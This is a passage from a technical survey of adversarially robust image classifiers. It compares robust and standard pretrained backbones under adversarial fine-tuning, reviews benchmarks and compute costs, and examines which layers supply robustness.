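| Cars | ResNet-50 | 2.9 | 19.3 | 45.8 | 44.2 |

With a fixed perturbation budget, the gain from robust pretraining averages 30.5 points. Raising the budget gradually for the ordinary backbones reduces the difference to 19.5 points, so about a third of the apparent gain came from using a fixed budget, which suits ordinary backbones badly. At 8/255, the difference falls from 26.4 points to 15.3.

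Extra pretraining images can't explain the robust backbones' remaining lead. The ordinary and robust versions of ViT and ResNet-50 were all pretrained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, yet the robust versions were still 14 to 31 points ahead when the ordinary ones were trained with a gradually rising perturbation budget. The ordinary ConvNeXt had also been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, but it trailed the robust ConvNeXt on all three datasets.

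A better schedule would probably narrow the difference further. On Cars, the ordinary Swin reached 48.6% with the best turning points in the earlier table, still 11.5 points below the robust Swin.

The ten-step attack doesn't seem to flatter the schedule much, at least for Swin. Ngnawé and colleagues ran AutoAttack on its Cars and Aircraft networks:

| Dataset and budget | Fixed, APGD | Fixed, AutoAttack | Scheduled, APGD | Scheduled, AutoAttack |
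|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 4/255 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Cars, 4/255 | 31.9% | 29.9% | 43.2% | 42.0% |
| Aircraft, 8/255 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 21.5% |
| Cars, 8/255 | 3.2% | 2.4% | 23.5% | 22.9% |

The scheduled networks lost at most 1.2 points. The fixed-budget figures for Cars differ slightly from the main results, which list 29.7% at 4/255 and 5.6% at 8/255 under APGD, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison with the schedule.

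### CLIP beats robust backbones on Cars

A CLIP backbone trained with a scheduled budget can be more robust than an adversarially pretrained one trained with a fixed budget. On Cars at 4/255, the CLIP ConvNeXt reached 74.1% robust accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt. It did worse on Aircraft (50.7% against 62.0%) and Caltech-256 (52.7% against 67.1%). Similarly, the CLIP ViT was 9.3 points ahead of the robust ViT on Cars, but 9.4 points behind on Aircraft and 11.1 behind on Caltech-256.

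These results refute the claim that robust pretraining is indispensable, but they don't show that ordinary pretraining is just as good. LAION-2B has about 1,500 times as many images as the ImageNet set used to pretrain the robust ConvNeXt. Many web captions also include a car's make and model, which may be why CLIP did so well on Cars in particular. A fairer test would compare CLIP with a robust backbone, such as ΔCLIP, that was pretrained on a similar number of captioned images.

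CLIP's lead on Cars was also measured only with ten-step APGD. The AutoAttack results for Swin make a large drop seem unlikely, but the ConvNeXt lead is only 5.7 points, and some of Hua and colleagues' fine-tuned networks were more than 5.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under ten-step PGD.

### The schedule on robust backbones

Robust backbones need the schedule much less, because the full attack doesn't stop them from learning. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the schedule raised clean accuracy in all 12 cases but lowered robust accuracy in 11 of them. The average loss of robust accuracy was about 8 points on Aircraft, 4.5 on Cars and 1 on Caltech-256.

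The likely cause is the schedule's first 12 epochs of ordinary full fine-tuning, a method that also erased robustness in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues. In the one clear exception, Ngnawé and colleagues trained the robust Swin on Cars at 8/255, twice its pretraining budget, and the schedule raised clean accuracy from 67.0% to 84.2% and robust accuracy from 31.9% to 39.1%. This fits the account of delayed learning, because the larger attack had probably slowed even this backbone's learning when the perturbation budget was fixed.

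Robust pretraining still helped after those 12 ordinary epochs. When both kinds of backbone followed the same schedule at 4/255, the robust ones scored higher in all 12 cases, by 15 points on average. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore remove the robustness measurable by an attack but leave the weights easier to make robust again.

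## Forty backbones compared under short and long fine-tuning, 2025

How much a robust backbone helps depends partly on how long the fine-tuning lasts. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and others compared 40 pretrained backbones on six small datasets under short and long fine-tuning. Robust backbones took the top three places both after five epochs of full fine-tuning and when only the head was trained. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary supervised pretraining came first, and the best robust backbone came ninth. However, all eight backbones ahead of the robust one were pretrained on more images, which weakens this result as evidence against robust pretraining.

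### The benchmark

Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned every backbone adversarially in three ways: all the weights for 50 epochs, all the weights for five epochs, and only the head for 50 epochs. They ran each with Mądry and colleagues' loss ("plain adversarial training" below) and with TRADES. That makes 80 combinations of backbone and loss for each kind of fine-tuning, and 1,440 runs in total over the six datasets. They set the TRADES weight β to 1, which favours clean accuracy more than the usual 6 does.

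The datasets are Caltech-101, FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Cars, Flowers-102, Oxford-IIIT Pet and UC Merced Land Use, a set of aerial images. Each has between 1,020 and 6,922 training images.

Only five of the 40 backbones are robust: a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt-T, a ConvNeXt-B, a ViT-B and a DeiT-S (a small vision transformer). All five were trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet, and four came from Singh and colleagues.

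The five tests of each fine-tuned network used unaltered images, common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow, and adversarial attacks with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits. An ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of all the pixel changes. The attacks came from AutoAttack, but the appendix describes switching to a different kind of perturbation for each test image. If this means switching among AutoAttack's four attacks, each image was tested against only one of them, which is a weaker test than using all four.

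### Two ways to combine 30 accuracies

Five tests on six datasets give 30 accuracies per combination. The sum score adds them up, so its maximum is 30, and dividing it by 30 gives the mean accuracy. The Borda score ranks all 80 combinations on each test and gives each one a point for every rank below it. An invented example with three networks and three tests shows how the two can disagree:

| Network | Clean | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Borda score | Sum score |
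|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 0% | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0.80 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 30% | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1.30 |
| C | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.03 |

B ranks first on both scores. A and C tie on the Borda score, even though C does no better than guessing among 100 classes, because C's 1% accuracy under attack ranks above A's 0%.

Something like this seems to have happened in the benchmark. With only the head trained, an ordinary EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES came tenth out of 80 on the Borda score. Its sum score was 0.54, slightly below the 0.55 expected from random guessing on all six datasets. A Swin-B with a sum score of 8.00 came eleventh.

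The sum score has the opposite weakness. Clean images and corruptions account for 12 of its 30 points, so a network with no adversarial robustness can still score well.

### The reversal

This table follows six of the 80 combinations through the three Borda rankings:

| Backbone and fine-tuning loss | Rank, 5 epochs | Rank, head only | Rank, 50 epochs | Mean accuracy, 5 epochs | Mean accuracy, 50 epochs |
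|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ConvNeXt-T, TRADES | 1 | 3 | 26 | 20.2% | 49.0% |
| Robust ResNet-50, plain | 2 | 7 | 36 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Robust DeiT-S, plain | 22 | 1 | 37 | 12.7% | 37.2% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-B, TRADES | 8 | 6 | 9 | 11.2% | 55.4% |
| Standard ConvNeXt-B, 1,000-class ImageNet, TRADES | 28 | 31 | 10 | 21.4% | 54.7% |
| Standard ConvNeXt-B, larger ImageNet, TRADES | 57 | 18 | 1 | 19.3% | 66.0% |

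The model that ranked first after long fine-tuning was only 57th after five epochs. The robust ConvNeXt-T fell from first to 26th with longer fine-tuning, though its accuracy more than doubled.

Five epochs is very little training in this benchmark. With batches of about 1,000 images, an epoch was a single weight update on Flowers-102 and about seven on Stanford Cars, so a whole run made between 5 and 35 updates. Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned for five epochs in 2019, but on CIFAR that meant 250,000 attacked images, compared with at most 35,000 here. No combination exceeded a mean accuracy of 26% in the short runs, and many stayed near chance, so the five-epoch ranking mostly shows which networks had begun to learn the task at all.

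The robust backbones' lead is also narrower on the sum score. They ranked first, third and fifth after five epochs, and first and fifth when only the head was trained, with standard backbones in between. The head-only ranking probably reflects the weakness of the sum score, since Hua and colleagues found that a head on fixed standard features had almost no robustness.

### The same architecture and the same images

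Each of the five robust backbones has a standard counterpart in the benchmark with the same architecture and supervised pretraining on the 1,000-class ImageNet. These pairs are a much fairer comparison than the overall ranking. The table gives the robust backbone's mean accuracy minus its counterpart's, in percentage points, averaged over the two losses:

| Network | 5 epochs | Head only | 50 epochs |
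|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | −8.9 | −3.8 | −0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T | +12.2 | +12.6 | −7.4 |
| ResNet-50 | +10.2 | +7.7 | +8.1 |
| DeiT-S | −7.1 | +19.0 | +15.2 |
| ViT-B | −4.4 | −6.8 | −11.3 |
| Average | +0.4 | +5.8 | +0.8 |

After 50 epochs, the robust backbones were on average no better than the standard ones, although some differences exceeded ten points in each direction. The robust backbones had a sizable average advantage only in the head-only runs, and that average probably understates the difference under attack.

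The Borda scores fit the reversal better. Of the ten pairs, counting each loss separately, the robust backbone had the higher Borda score in eight after five epochs, eight with only the head trained, and five after 50 epochs. A robust backbone that did better on the three attacks but worse on clean images would produce this mixture of results in the short runs. It therefore seems that robust pretraining helps when fine-tuning is short or restricted, but that the advantage becomes unreliable over a longer run.

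Some of the variation probably comes from tuning. Heuillet and colleagues tuned every combination separately, but they gave each search 140 minutes on one GPU regardless of network size, so large networks got fewer trials. They chose this limit because practitioners face the same constraint. It is sensible for comparing what people can achieve with a given amount of compute, but less suitable for finding out what a backbone is capable of. The robust ViT-B, for example, had a mean accuracy of only 5% to 6% with a trained head, even though the tests included clean images. Hua and colleagues' robust ViT-B, from a different group, had reached 48% under PGD on Caltech-256 in the same way, so the benchmark's ViT-B runs look like failures of training.

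The larger pretraining set explains more of the final ranking than robust pretraining does. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning with TRADES, the ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the larger ImageNet was 11.3 points ahead of the standard ConvNeXt-B pretrained on the 1,000-class version. The robust ConvNeXt-B was 0.7 points ahead of that standard network and ranked highest among the backbones that used only the 1,000-class ImageNet. The comparison didn't include a robust backbone pretrained on the larger set, so we don't know whether one would have beaten the winner.

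### How much of the score is ℓ∞ robustness

The other experiments on small datasets measured plain ℓ∞ robust accuracy. Heuillet and colleagues' ranking tables list only the combined scores, and the separate accuracies are in the project's code repository.

The winner's average accuracy under the three kinds of attack was at least 43%. The clean and corrupted image tests could contribute at most 12 of its 19.79 points, so at least 7.79 must have come from the 18 attack tests. On Caltech-101 and Land Use, the best combinations were above 80% on all five tests, including the ℓ∞ attack.

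The combined score predicts ℓ∞ robustness less well for the robust backbones than for the others. After 50 epochs, the average absolute rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.80 across all 80 combinations but 0.71 among the robust backbones, the lowest for any type of pretraining.

Ngnawé and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, fine-tuned a robust and a standard ConvNeXt-B at a fixed budget of 4/255 and found the robust one 6 to 58 points ahead in plain ℓ∞ accuracy. In the benchmark, the same standard ConvNeXt-B was slightly ahead of the robust one, with a mean accuracy of 50.4% against 45.9%.

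These results are hard to reconcile fully. The robust weights came from different groups, and the benchmark's score includes much besides ℓ∞ attacks, so a backbone ranked ninth overall may not rank ninth in ℓ∞ robustness. Heuillet and colleagues also searched for longer, and they minimised the adversarial training loss on held-out images instead of going by clean accuracy. A better search may have rescued standard backbones that would otherwise have failed at a fixed budget.

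### Types of pretraining

Image-text pretraining had the best average ranking after 50 epochs. But averages over types compare different architectures, and architecture matters a lot here. Convolutional networks were best on all six datasets. These are the mean accuracies for the two architectures that appear with the most kinds of pretraining, after 50 epochs with TRADES:

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
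|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 1,000-class ImageNet | 54.7% | 41.7% |
| Supervised, larger ImageNet | 66.0% | 30.7% |
| Supervised, larger ImageNet, then 1,000-class | 56.7% | 25.9% |
| Image-text, LAION-2B | 64.7% | 42.8% |
| Mixed: image-text, then supervised | 48.8% | 50.8% |
| Self-supervised, masked images | – | 36.4% |
| Self-supervised, DINO | – | 17.8% |
| Robust, 1,000-class ImageNet | 55.4% | 30.9% |

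The ranking of pretraining methods varied by backbone. Mixed pretraining was the best choice for ViT-B and the worst for ConvNeXt-B. Moving to the larger ImageNet raised one backbone's score by 11 points and lowered the other's by 11. Perhaps the two architectures need different pretraining, but differences in how well each search went could also produce gaps this large.

Results for self-supervised pretraining without text varied just as widely. EVA-02, a transformer trained to fill in masked parts of images from the larger ImageNet, reached 58.7% and ranked sixth overall. DINO, which trains a network to give consistent features for different views of an image, ranked near the bottom.

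Hua and colleagues found CLIP a poor starting point, but their finding may not extend to convolutional networks. They tested a CLIP ViT-B with plain adversarial training, and that combination also did badly in the benchmark, with a mean accuracy of 28.5%. The CLIP ConvNeXt-B reached 51.4% with the same loss.

### Does robust pretraining help large networks less?

Heuillet and colleagues report that going from medium to large networks raised the average Borda score by 12% for robust backbones, 43% for supervised ones, and 80% for self-supervised ones trained without text. Each percentage is the difference between the two scores divided by their average. They suggest that robust pretraining may bring limited gains at larger sizes, and that small robust backbones, which hardly anyone has trained, deserve more attention.

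The first suggestion is based on very few networks. The large robust group consists of a ConvNeXt-B, which did well, and a ViT-B, which did badly. The medium group contains no ordinary ViT, so the comparison changes the architecture along with the size. ConvNeXt is the only family with a robust backbone at both sizes, and within it the robust backbones gained more from the increase in size. By the same formula, the Borda score rose 32% from ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B with robust pretraining and 13% with standard pretraining on the same ImageNet dataset.

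Heuillet and colleagues note that part of the 12% figure also comes from a high starting point. The medium robust backbones averaged 1,274 Borda points, compared with 999 for the medium supervised ones. Among large networks, the supervised ones scored higher, at 1,552 to 1,438, but some of them had been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet.

### Changing the loss between the two stages

Heuillet and colleagues found that, on five of six datasets, the best robust combination after 50 epochs used a different loss in fine-tuning than in pretraining. They calculate a probability of 0.041 that chance alone would produce this result, and call it the first evidence that switching losses can help.

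The calculation looks too favourable. A value of 0.041 follows if a switched combination has a 40% chance of coming first. But every backbone was fine-tuned once with each loss, so half of the combinations were switched. With a 50% chance, switched combinations would come first at least five times out of six with a probability of 11%. The average difference between switched and unswitched combinations wasn't significant either (p = 0.42).

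The effect of switching losses is also hard to separate from the effect of TRADES itself. Singh and colleagues had used plain adversarial training for their four backbones, so switching losses meant fine-tuning with TRADES, which did better across the benchmark in general. The standard counterparts provide a comparison because they had no adversarial loss to switch from. Using TRADES instead of plain adversarial training raised mean accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for the four robust backbones and 2.6 points for their counterparts, which gives some support for switching. However, the robust ResNet-50 lost 6.5 points with TRADES, while its counterpart gained 3.3.

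### Counting the computation

Suppose someone wants robust classifiers for n tasks. If pretraining takes P units of computation and each fine-tuning run takes F, the total is

$$C(n) = P + nF$$

An ordinary backbone is free to download, so its P is zero for the user. Training a robust backbone pays for itself only if it makes each fine-tuning run cheaper, and the number of tasks needed to break even is

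$$n^* = \frac{P_{\text{robust}}}{F_{\text{standard}} - F_{\text{robust}}}$$

The formula assumes that both routes end with the same robust accuracy.

Adversarially fine-tuning a ConvNeXt-B on 6,922 Stanford Cars training images with a seven-step attack takes eight passes per image per epoch under the K+1 rule, so 50 epochs from the standard backbone take about 2.77 million passes. If the robust backbone is trained with Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch recipe, which starts from downloaded standard weights and uses two attack steps, that training takes 150 passes for each of 1.28 million ImageNet images, or 192 million in total. A longer version with 250 epochs and three attack steps takes 1.28 billion passes.

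| Epochs needed from the robust backbone | Passes saved per task | Tasks to repay 50-epoch pretraining | Tasks to repay 250-epoch pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.49 million | 78 | 514 |
| 25 | 1.38 million | 139 | 925 |
| 50 | 0 | Never | Never |

Few people have 78 tasks like this. The estimates for the earlier CIFAR experiments were lower, at 12 and 27 tasks, because CIFAR is larger and fine-tuning on it takes more compute. With 50,000 target images at the same resolution, the estimate in the first row would fall from 78 tasks to 11.

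The hyperparameter search can take more compute than the final run. If finding good settings takes ten full runs per task, including the final one, the compute saved per task is ten times as large and the break-even point falls from 78 tasks to 8. That much searching is plausible in research, given that about six of the benchmark's seven GPU-years went to prototypes, ablations and early results. A gradually rising perturbation budget would raise the break-even point again, because its attack-free epochs reduce the compute needed to fine-tune the ordinary backbone by about a fifth.

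One fine-tuning run took Ngnawé and colleagues between 15 minutes and an hour on four H100 GPUs, or one to four GPU-hours. If an epoch takes the same time in both stages, the 50-epoch pretraining would need roughly 70 to 280 GPU-hours. A laboratory could manage that, but it is a lot of computation for a single small task.

Heuillet and colleagues also recommend head-only training as a low-compute way to predict which backbones will do well after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. It was a better predictor than five epochs of full fine-tuning, especially with TRADES. However, a head-only update takes only slightly less computation than a full one, because the attack still has to run through the whole backbone. With seven attack steps, a head-only update takes about 15 forward passes and a full one takes 17, using Bartoldson and colleagues' way of counting. Robust backbones also do relatively well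 in head-only training, so screening this way would tend to favour them.

When a robust backbone is available to download, as all five in the benchmark were, P is zero for both backbones, and any reduction in fine-tuning saves computation from the first task onwards. If five epochs were enough, each task would take a tenth of the computation.

Five epochs of fine-tuning were far too few in the benchmark. Even the robust ConvNeXt-T that ranked first after five epochs had a mean accuracy of 20.2%, while its standard counterpart reached 52.0% after 50 epochs with the same loss. A robust backbone might catch up after 15 or 25 epochs, but Heuillet and colleagues did not test any length between 5 and 50.

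## Which training stage and which layers supply the robustness

The effects of adversarial pretraining and adversarial fine-tuning depend on each other, so we can't attribute a fixed share of a network's robustness to either stage. The evidence on layers is more consistent. In most studies, a network becomes robust only if its early layers do, though one experiment on CIFAR-10 points to the middle layers instead.

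### Credit that doesn't add up

Replacing one training stage with its standard version shows how much robust accuracy depends on that stage, but not what share of the robustness it supplied, because the losses from replacing each stage can add up to more than 100%. In Chen and colleagues' Selfie experiment, replacing adversarial fine-tuning with ordinary full fine-tuning lowered robust accuracy from 51.05% to zero, while replacing the robust start with a standard one lowered it by only 0.63 points. For Swin on Aircraft, at a fixed budget of 4/255, replacing the robust start lowered robust accuracy from 56.5% to 4.8%, a loss of more than nine tenths. If ordinary full fine-tuning would also have erased Swin's robustness on Aircraft, as it did on Caltech-256, the two losses would add up to almost 200% of the original robust accuracy.

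The two stages' shares of the robustness add up to more than 100% when each stage achieves little without the other. On Aircraft, the robust weights let the network learn the task under attack, and adversarial fine-tuning probably kept it from losing its robustness as it learned. On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning worked about equally well from either starting point. The shares of 99% and 13% that Hua and colleagues calculated for adversarial fine-tuning also hold only for one particular starting point.

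The stages can also overlap, in which case their shares of the robustness add up to less than the total. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze it and trained a new head on the same dataset. The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Backbone pretraining | Head training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
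|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial, with labels | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Ordinary | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial, contrastive | Adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |

Adversarially training the head added 10.8 points with ordinary features, but only 5.5 with robust features learned with labels. Those robust features added 42.8 points with an ordinary head and 37.5 with an adversarially trained one.

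The 10.8-point gain from head training overstates how much robustness it adds. It reaches 10.9% robust accuracy, but a network that gave every image the same answer would score 10% on a ten-class dataset. Head training also lowered clean accuracy by 47.8 points, which Xing and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of a linear head.

### When the start matters most

One explanation for the contrast between CIFAR-10 and Aircraft is that the starting point matters when the target task offers too little data or training time to learn robustness from scratch. Consistent with this, Hua and colleagues found that, with full fine-tuning, robust backbones helped much more on Caltech-256 than on CIFAR-10, which has over three times as many training images.

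The number of images can't be the only factor, however. Imagenette has only 9,469 training images, yet Ngnawé and colleagues' ordinary Swin, which had already learned the classes, still did well there at a fixed budget. The outcome seems to depend on how much the network still has to learn relative to the available training data.

Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, varied the amount of data by training on subsets of CIFAR-100. Adversarial fine-tuning from a robust ImageNet backbone beat adversarial training from random weights. With very few images per class, freezing the robust backbone and training only a head on clean images worked better still, and was about three times faster. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave the most robust network, so fine-tuning contributes more as the target dataset grows. The experiment did not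 include adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary pretrained backbone, so it can't show whether the gain from robust pretraining shrinks as the dataset grows.

Training time has been tested more directly, and the results count against the explanation. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, adversarially trained networks that locate and label the objects in a photograph. They used PASCAL VOC, which has 16,551 training images and 20 kinds of object, and a budget of 8/255. After 24 epochs, a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone reached an average precision under attack of 32.2 out of 100 from a robust start, and at most 20.0 from an ordinary one. Training for much longer from the ordinary start raised the score slightly before it levelled off, still far below 32.2. On MS-COCO, with 118,287 training images and a budget of 4/255,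 three different detectors gained 7 to 9 points from a robust start, which is a large gain for a dataset more than twice the size of CIFAR-10.

Li and colleagues also found that the learning rate can decide whether the start matters:

| Backbone start | Optimizer | Backbone learning rate | Clean precision | Precision under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
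| Ordinary | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | Zero (fixed) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The ordinary backbones in this table had first learned to detect objects in unaltered PASCAL VOC images. SGD and AdamW are two common rules for updating weights. With AdamW at the full learning rate, starting from a robust backbone raised the score by 1.2 points. Reducing the backbone's learning rate to a tenth raised the score by 11 points, and even a fixed backbone did better than one trained at the full rate. Large updates had apparently overwritten most of what the backbone had learned. Chen and colleagues also used a high learning rate, so the small differences in the 2020 grid seem less likely to be due to CIFAR-10.

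Starting from a pretrained model can also reduce robustness when data is plentiful. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (Gowda, Zonooz and Arani, 2024) reports that a ResNet-18 had 51.3% accuracy under PGD after plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but 43.9% when adversarial training started from a model trained normally on the same images. With TRADES, the figures were 52.8% and 50.8%. The baseline results came from earlier papers, so some of the gap may come from differences in training.

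### Retraining some layers and freezing others

To find out which layers matter for robustness, researchers adversarially train one part of a network and freeze the rest. Li and colleagues did this for 80 epochs with a ResNet-50 that had ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They split the network into a shallow and a deep part with about the same number of weights, and tested robustness with 20-step PGD at 4/255.

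| Part trained adversarially | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 80.64% | 38.56% |
| Deep | 76.22% | 9.88% |

The proposed explanation is that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so it is easier to suppress near the input. But the choice of where to cut the network limits what the result shows. The later layers of a ResNet-50 are much wider, and the last ten hold more than half of the weights, so the "shallow" part must contain about 40 of the 50 layers. The experiment shows that adversarially training only the last few layers isn't enough, which is a weaker claim than that robustness comes from the early ones. There is also no result for training the whole network, so we don't know how much freezing the deep part hurt the result.

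Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, divided ResNet and VGG networks (an older convolutional design) more finely, into six modules. They reset all the modules before or after a chosen point and retrained only those. On CIFAR-10, networks were robust if and only if their early modules had been adversarially trained. In a ResNet-18, the first layer gave the largest single gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but hardly changed its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the middle modules also mattered.

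Shafahi and colleagues divided robust Wide ResNets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 17 blocks and retrained more and more of the blocks on clean images, starting with the last. Retraining the final blocks left robustness intact, and retraining only the very last ones raised it slightly. Robustness dropped suddenly once they included enough earlier blocks.

Robust early layers are not enough by themselves. Chen and colleagues kept three robust Rotation blocks fixed and trained the rest of the network. The network ended up far less robust when they used clean images for this training than when they used attacked ones. The later layers can still learn to depend on weaknesses that remain in the early features.

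Gowda and colleagues' results conflict with the emphasis on early layers. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images and then adversarially retrained some of its four blocks. Retraining only the first block lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Retraining the second and third blocks worked best, giving higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarially training the whole network. The first-block result is compatible with Siddiqui and Breuel, since the first seven layers of a ResNet-18 extend into the second block, so the first block alone might well be too little. But in their account, a network whose first block was never adversarially trained shouldn't be robust at all. The two groups used different training recipes (for example, Siddiqui and Breuel mixed clean images into adversarial retraining on CIFAR-10), but it is unclear whether that explains the conflict.

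### Swapping layers in CLIP

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that early layers supply most of the robustness in a transformer. The study replaced parts of a standard CLIP model, from the input onwards, with those of FARE, a version of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, and tested each hybrid on Caltech-256 with AutoAttack at 4/255. Standard CLIP scored 0%. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into features, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the first attention module, where information first passes between patches, raised it to 80.7%. Replacing the remaining layers added little.

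Nie and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning had turned the embedding layer into something like a blur filter, which strengthens broad shapes and weakens the fine detail that attacks exploit. The first attention block responded in nearly the same way to every image. The cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images averaged 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. Ordinary processing of edges and textures seems to have moved to later blocks, since the early blocks of standard CLIP most resembled the third to sixth blocks of the robust models.

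Replacing more of CLIP's deeper layers with FARE's lowered both clean and robust accuracy on a new dataset, Flowers-102, which suggests that FARE's deeper layers had overfitted to ImageNet. Nie and colleagues therefore left all of CLIP's weights unchanged. They instead blurred the input and added a fixed signal, optimised on about 2,000 images, to the first block. Averaged over 16 datasets, this beat FARE by 10.8 points on clean images and 4.4 points under attack. If the result holds for other backbones, much of what adversarial fine-tuning does to CLIP's deeper layers is unnecessary.

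*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. It reports that neutralising an attack's effect in a vision transformer's first layer restores high accuracy, while neutralising it only in the last layers leaves accuracy near zero. The first-layer result is to be expected, because every later layer then receives nearly clean features.

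Measuring how similar a network's features are on clean and attacked images can mislead about which layers supply robustness, because it shows where an attack does damage and not where the network could have stopped it. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Gowda and colleagues found that these features were alike in the early layers and diverged in the last. Ghofrani and colleagues found that networks were more robust when the features stayed similar near the end. Both findings are compatible with the early layers supplying most of the robustness, since any effect of the attack that they failed to suppress would show up in the last layers.

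Training on milder disturbances may not change the features in the same way. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on corrupted images, such as blurred ones. Its attention patterns changed, but a sparse decomposition of its features showed no fundamental change. They didn't use worst-case attacks, so the result is weak evidence about adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it.

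### What adversarial pretraining does to features

Xing and colleagues offer a theory of why a robust backbone can pass on its robustness to a head trained only on clean images. In their model, an image has d underlying features X, of which only about k are present (non-zero) at a time, with k much smaller than d. The network sees a rotated and noisy version, Z = MX + ξ, where M is the rotation and ξ the noise. The correct answer depends on X. The network has one hidden layer:

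$$f(z) = \sum_{h} a_h\,\sigma(z^\top W_h,\, b_h), \qquad \sigma(v,b) = \begin{cases} v & |v| \ge b \\ 0 & |v| < b \end{cases}$$

Each hidden node h passes on its signal v only if v is stronger than the threshold b, which screens out noise. A node is "purified" if it responds to a single feature and mixed if it responds to several.

Mixed nodes let an attacker change the output through more features. Suppose an image contains 10 of 1,000 possible features. If every node is purified, only the nodes for those 10 features are open, and the attacker can use only those. If the nodes instead combine features in fixed groups of ten, the 10 features may open nodes that cover 100, and the attacker can use all 100. If the perturbation's overall (ℓ2) size is limited, the damage grows with the square root of the number of usable features, so it is about three times as large with mixed nodes.

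Mixed and purified nodes can do equally well on clean data, so ordinary training does not favor purified ones. Xing and colleagues prove that many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss while remaining easy to attack. But a network can come close to the lowest adversarial loss only if nearly all its nodes are purified.

The same holds for contrastive pretraining, but only because it also compares different images. Two views of the same image lack the same features, so if an attacker adds a missing feature to one view, the comparison multiplies it by zero. A different image may contain that feature, in which case the attack changes the result.

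If pretraining purifies every node, a head trained on clean images loses only on the order of ε√k under attack. After ordinary pretraining, it can lose far more. The proof shows that some of the best backbones for clean data are this vulnerable, not that ordinary training always finds one. The CIFAR-10 results fit the theory, since a clean-trained head was robust only on top of robust features. The direct evidence for purification is weaker, though the first-layer filters of adversarially trained networks do look simpler, with fewer colours in each.

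The theory also assumes that the new task uses the same underlying features as pretraining. An earlier experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows how much this matters. They adversarially trained a backbone on half of CIFAR-100's classes, froze it and trained a new head on clean images. Robust accuracy was 25.2% on the same 50 classes and 15.9% on the other 50, a drop of more than a third even though the images came from the same dataset.

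### A proof for linear transformers

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved that adversarial pretraining can supply all the robustness a new task needs. The model is a transformer with a simplified, linear form of attention. It learns in context, using N clean labelled examples of a new task to predict the label of a query without changing any weights. The attacker can perturb only the query.

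Every task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs of the form x = yUa. The vector a comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which are the same for all tasks. The rotation U is different for each task, and the model has to infer what it needs to know about U from the examples. For a given task, the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack weights the input by

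$$w = U(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$$

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the perturbation budget.

A small example shows what τ does. One feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. With τ = 0, each weight is the mean divided by the variance, which gives 1 and 10. The classifier relies more on the second feature because it varies so little, but an attacker can easily reverse that feature because its mean is so small. With τ = 1, which corresponds to a perturbation of total size 0.51, the weights are 0.50 and 0.10. By Kumano's error formula, the attack then succeeds on 31% of inputs instead of 99%, while the error on clean inputs rises from 8% to 15%.

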